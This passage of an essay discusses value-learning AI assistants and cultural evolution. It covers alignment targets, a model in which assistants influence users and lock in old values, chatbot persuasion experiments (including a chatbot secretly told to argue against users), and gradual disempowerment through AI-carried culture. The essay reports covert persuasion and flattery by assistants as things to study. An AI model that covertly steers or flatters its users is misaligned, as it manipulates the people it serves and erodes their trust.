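| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want after learning more and growing up together | Refuses if he would predictably regret the attack |
| Negotiated standards | What people, including possible victims, have agreed that assistants may do | Refuses to help with violence, but offers to draft a demand for an apology |
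| Parliament of AIs | Whether AIs with different moral views agree | Does nothing unless nearly all of them approve |

The assistant that serves present values looks dangerous, but its designers could tell it to also consider the values of the other man, who presumably doesn't want to be beaten. That works less well in a community where both men accept the code and would despise an assistant that interfered. Negotiated standards might also permit the fight if only that community negotiated them, but would probably forbid it if people everywhere took part.

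Yudkowsky designed his proposal for an AI that acts for all humanity, but in ordinary life he advises someone who wants to help a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people guess badly and like to interfere. An assistant could follow that advice by telling the man that the insult was a misunderstanding, if it was, or by asking him to wait until morning.

Dale and Saad also think the right target may depend on how much an AI can affect. If a personal assistant can affect only its user, following the user's preferences may be fine, but no single person's wishes should govern a system that could shape humanity's future. Revenge falls between these cases because it affects at least one other person.

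If the man wants to resign from a good job because his manager insulted him, he stands to lose the most. An assistant that serves his present values writes the letter. One that serves only evolved preferences points out that he may lose income and standing, and has no reason to treat his code of honour as more than a means to respect. One that tries to anticipate his reflection asks him to wait a day before deciding. Under negotiated standards, an assistant could probably give its opinion once and then do as he asks. A parliament of AIs might split over the letter and leave it unwritten, which would keep him in a job he thinks a man of honour should leave.

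## How a value learner changes the culture it learns from

When an assistant refuses to help a man take revenge and explains why, the man may feel differently about the next insult. If he then teaches his sons to let insults go, the assistant has helped to pass on a norm. Another assistant that later learns the sons' values from their behaviour will treat the norm as theirs, because it can't tell that the first assistant influenced them.

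*Machine Culture*, a paper by Brinkmann, Baumann, Henrich and colleagues, argues that machines now affect every part of cultural evolution. They produce new variants, pass existing ones to people who learn from chatbots, and influence which variants people adopt by choosing what people see online. The board game Go is a well-measured example. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it calculated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. The quality of professional play had hardly improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after the match. Players copied some of the program's ideas and also developed new moves of their own. Researchers could tell that the players had improved because Go has an agreed measure of success, but there is no such measure for a change in how people answer insults.

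### An assistant that lags behind its user

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values and also influences them. Their model has many dimensions, but one is enough to show how it works. Let V be how strongly a man believes in answering insults, M his assistant's estimate of V, and E the value that would serve him best in present conditions. At each step the assistant corrects a fraction λ of its error:

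M' = M + λ(V − M)

The man's own value changes for several reasons at once (some letters differ from the original):

V' = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(N − V) + noise

Here w is how fast he learns from experience, N is the average value among his acquaintances, and s is how much they influence him. The noise term represents his own experimenting. The assistant pulls him towards its estimate, M, with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust an assistant that acts consistently on its picture of them, but they acknowledge that it is a kind of influence. Since M averages his past values, the assistant pulls him back towards them.

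Now suppose that conditions change steadily, so that E moves by v at each step. We can leave out the noise and the acquaintances, since Tomašev and colleagues prove that social influence doesn't affect the population's average when everybody faces the same E. Eventually V and M also move by v at each step, but they trail behind E. The estimate can move that fast only if λ(V − M) = v, so it stays v/λ behind the man. He can move that fast only if w(E − V) − αv/λ = v, which gives

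E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a man without an assistant stays 0.1 behind the best value. If he has an assistant with λ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, he stays 0.5 behind, and the assistant's estimate stays 0.7 behind. An assistant that learned four times as fast, with λ = 0.2, would reduce his lag to 0.2. Tomašev and colleagues derive the same formula for any number of dimensions.

The man is unlikely to notice the problem. The gap between him and his assistant is v/λ, or 0.2 in the example, however strongly the assistant influences him. In the model, people use an assistant with probability exp(−γ(V − M)²), which is 82% here with the paper's default γ of 5. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which a person keeps relying on an assistant that matches him well while both fall behind the world. Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding the mismatch. Oddly, usage doesn't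 affect α in the basic model, so an assistant keeps influencing people who have stopped using it.

The simulations had 1,000 pairs of users and assistants and 60 dimensions of value. Under steady change, stronger influence left people further from the best values. It also slowed their recovery after a sudden change, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In one run, the best values jumped at step 30. A population with α = 0.1 soon adapted, while one with α = 0.5 was still far behind when the run ended at step 150, and its members were still using their assistants heavily.

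Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped and treat the result as a model of value lock-in, in which old values persist because something keeps people from revising them. But they also prove that every such displacement eventually fades. With their default values for λ and w, the equations imply that a third of it would remain after about 21 steps without an assistant, 43 steps with α = 0.1 and 132 steps with α = 0.5. The run ended 120 steps after the jump, so it shows a long delay, not a permanent trap. The delay could still outlast a person's working life, depending on how much time a step represents.

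Lock-in becomes more serious if people's values also shape their conditions, as when a legislature follows public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues add a term that pulls E towards the population's average value at a rate κ. With κ = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, conditions change at two thirds of the speed they would if opinion had no effect on them, and at only 29% of that speed when the assistants are included.

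Assistants can also make groups more alike. Suppose the best value is +1 for one community and −1 for another, and a developer gives every assistant a fixed set of principles at 0. If assistants pull people toward 0 as strongly as experience pulls them toward their own community's best value, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if their members never meet. The variance between them falls to a quarter of what it was, which leaves less variation for competition between groups to act on.

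### Letting go of the user

The proposed remedy is to vary the assistant's influence, α, which in the model falls when a person is far from the best values and recovers as he catches up. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden change and found that varying α let a user move away from his old values, whereas a fixed α of 0.8 had kept him near them. Lowering α alone left the assistant's estimate out of date, so the assistant pulled him back once its influence recovered. Raising λ at the same time prevented this.

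To do any of this, the assistant would have to know how far its user is from the best values, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need a substitute for that knowledge. Without knowing E, it could instead learn faster whenever the user's behavior starts to differ from its estimate. Slow learning holds people to their past, but fast learning gives too much weight to their moods and could mistake an insulted man's passing anger for a change of values.

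The assumption that a best set of values exists is harder to accept. In the model, E is the set of values that brings people the most utility under present conditions. Tomašev and colleagues interpret utility as happiness or success in coordinating with others, but the two can differ. If a town becomes lawless and men who don't retaliate lose their property, E moves towards retaliation. An assistant that reminds a peaceful man of his old convictions would then count as harmful, though he might be grateful for it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model cannot distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to past values may sometimes protect people.

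There may also be more than one best value. Punishment can stabilise almost any norm, so a man's best value may depend on which norm his neighbours already enforce. The model offers no way to say that one town's norm is better than another's.

The result that stronger influence always does harm also depends on how the model defines influence. The assistant's only information about the world is its user's past values, so it can only slow his adjustment to changed conditions. An assistant that told him the police had become reliable would help him adjust faster.

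### How far chatbots change people's views

Whether this matters in practice depends partly on the size of α. Many experiments show that chatbots can change people's views in a single conversation. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes one with over 2,300 Americans in 2024. Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump bot for about six minutes moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses a study with nearly 77,000 participants and 707 political issues, in which each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

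In these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and made sure the conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

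Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21. The open conversation had an advantage because participants answered immediately afterwards. But in a separate test about social media, more than half of a persuasive conversation's effect remained three weeks later.

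Covert persuasion was weak partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, since the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark may persuade less than a sustained discussion. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

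This is good evidence that a company could not easily change people's politics by secretly altering a chatbot's instructions, but it is weaker evidence about value learners. Velez and colleagues studied one policy and had the chatbot argue against the user, whereas the assistant in the model reinforces what the user already thinks. The user is less likely to notice or resist that kind of influence, and none of these experiments measures it. People also ask assistants openly how to deal with an insult or an ageing parent, and the answers may resemble the open conversation more than the covert one.

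Small effects can matter when they all push in the same direction. In the earlier food-sharing example, a shift of one percentage point could decide the outcome in a village close to the threshold. But few norms are that close to a threshold at any given time, and the effects of assistants that give different advice would partly cancel out.

### Culture that doesn't need human carriers

The model assumes that every assistant learns from a person. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what happens as AI systems increasingly produce, transmit and consume culture. They argue that culture has stayed tolerable for people partly because it depended on them to carry it. Harmful variants could spread, but a variant that badly damaged the people who held it tended to disappear when their community failed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this limit never guaranteed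 good lives, and it worked only because ideas had no other carriers.

Kulveit (2026), in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, uses a disaster in southern Africa to illustrate the limit on how harmful an idea can be to the people who hold it. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman, Nongqawuse, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody believes the prophecy now, and Kulveit compares it to a disease that kills its hosts too quickly to spread. A disease that lives mainly in another species can keep spreading however deadly it is to humans, and he argues that the same would be true of ideas that live mainly in AI systems.

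Culture has already passed through machines in small ways. In 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea from an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article. "Sydney", the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, became famous online and entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models can now easily imitate it. But developers usually change their products to prevent such transmission, so people still control which variants carried by machines survive. That control would weaken if AI systems mostly learned from one another.

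One commenter on Kulveit's essay objects that more than nine million Xhosa are alive today, so the deaths of its believers don't explain why the prophecy died out. People probably abandoned it when it failed, which suggests that human judgement also limits harmful ideas. Another commenter replies that people can reject a belief after seeing it ruin their neighbours, but that this doesn't work when the belief is global or its harm is slow to appear.

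A more basic objection is that culture no longer selected for human welfare would be indifferent to humans, not hostile. Most of the world's ideas have never depended on the Xhosa to survive, yet they have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa. The objection is right, so Kulveit's argument cannot show that AI-carried culture will probably be terrible, only that one reason to expect otherwise has gone. Indifference can still be dangerous if humans and AI systems compete for the same land or energy. Kulveit expects the harm to be less direct, coming from ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them, or to hand the future to AI as its rightful heir. It is unclear why selection among machines would favour these ideas, since the variants that AI systems copy best might be meaningless to people.

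Social media offers a partial test, because platforms already spread ideas whether or not they are good for users. The results have been bad in places but not catastrophic. One commenter puts the chance of an existential disaster from such ideas at about 10% if people have trustworthy AI advisers. Others think that rich people, or people with loyal assistants, could protect themselves. Kulveit answers that wealth does not protect people from ideas that change what they want. A loyal assistant does not protect its user either if it adopts the user's new goals.

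Another commenter proposes preserving the values of AI systems so that the systems' culture can't drift away from human interests. This would be deliberate value lock-in, which Tomašev and colleagues regard as the danger. The two positions are compatible if a machine keeps a few fixed commitments, such as not deceiving people, but can still revise its understanding of each user's values.

### Had selection already weakened?

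The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that cultural evolution was in trouble before AI arrived. Three hundred years ago, he writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Nation states then reduced these cultures to a few hundred, and a global elite has since converged on a single one. Peace and wealth let failing cultures survive, while activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Norms also have less time to adapt, because the world economy now doubles in under twenty years, when it once took about a thousand. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and sees falling birth rates as its clearest symptom.

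Robin Hanson distinguishes practices that individuals can change, such as business methods, from norms that a whole society has to share. He says selection still works well on the first kind, but shared norms can improve only if whole cultures compete. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he predicts that groups such as the Amish, who number about 400,000 and double every twenty years, will eventually replace the present civilisation. At that rate, there would be about 410 million Amish in two centuries and 13 billion in three. This assumes that they maintain their birth rate and that their children continue to stay in the community throughout that time.

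Hanson may exaggerate how uniform the world has become, given how much values still differ between countries. His forecast that innovation will stop as populations shrink is also uncertain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Boyd and Richerson's view that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

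*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as it always has. Hanson answers that people should care because they value things that would be lost, such as open inquiry. That is a good reason to want one's culture to survive, but it is a judgement from within that culture. The same judgement also counts against restoring the old pressures, since the wars and famines that once removed failing cultures killed people however good their norms were.

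Hanson suggests that AI systems could strengthen cultural selection again, but only if they were free to develop their own cultures independently of humans. Kulveit fears such independent cultures because selection would favour whatever helped them survive, whether or not it was good for people.
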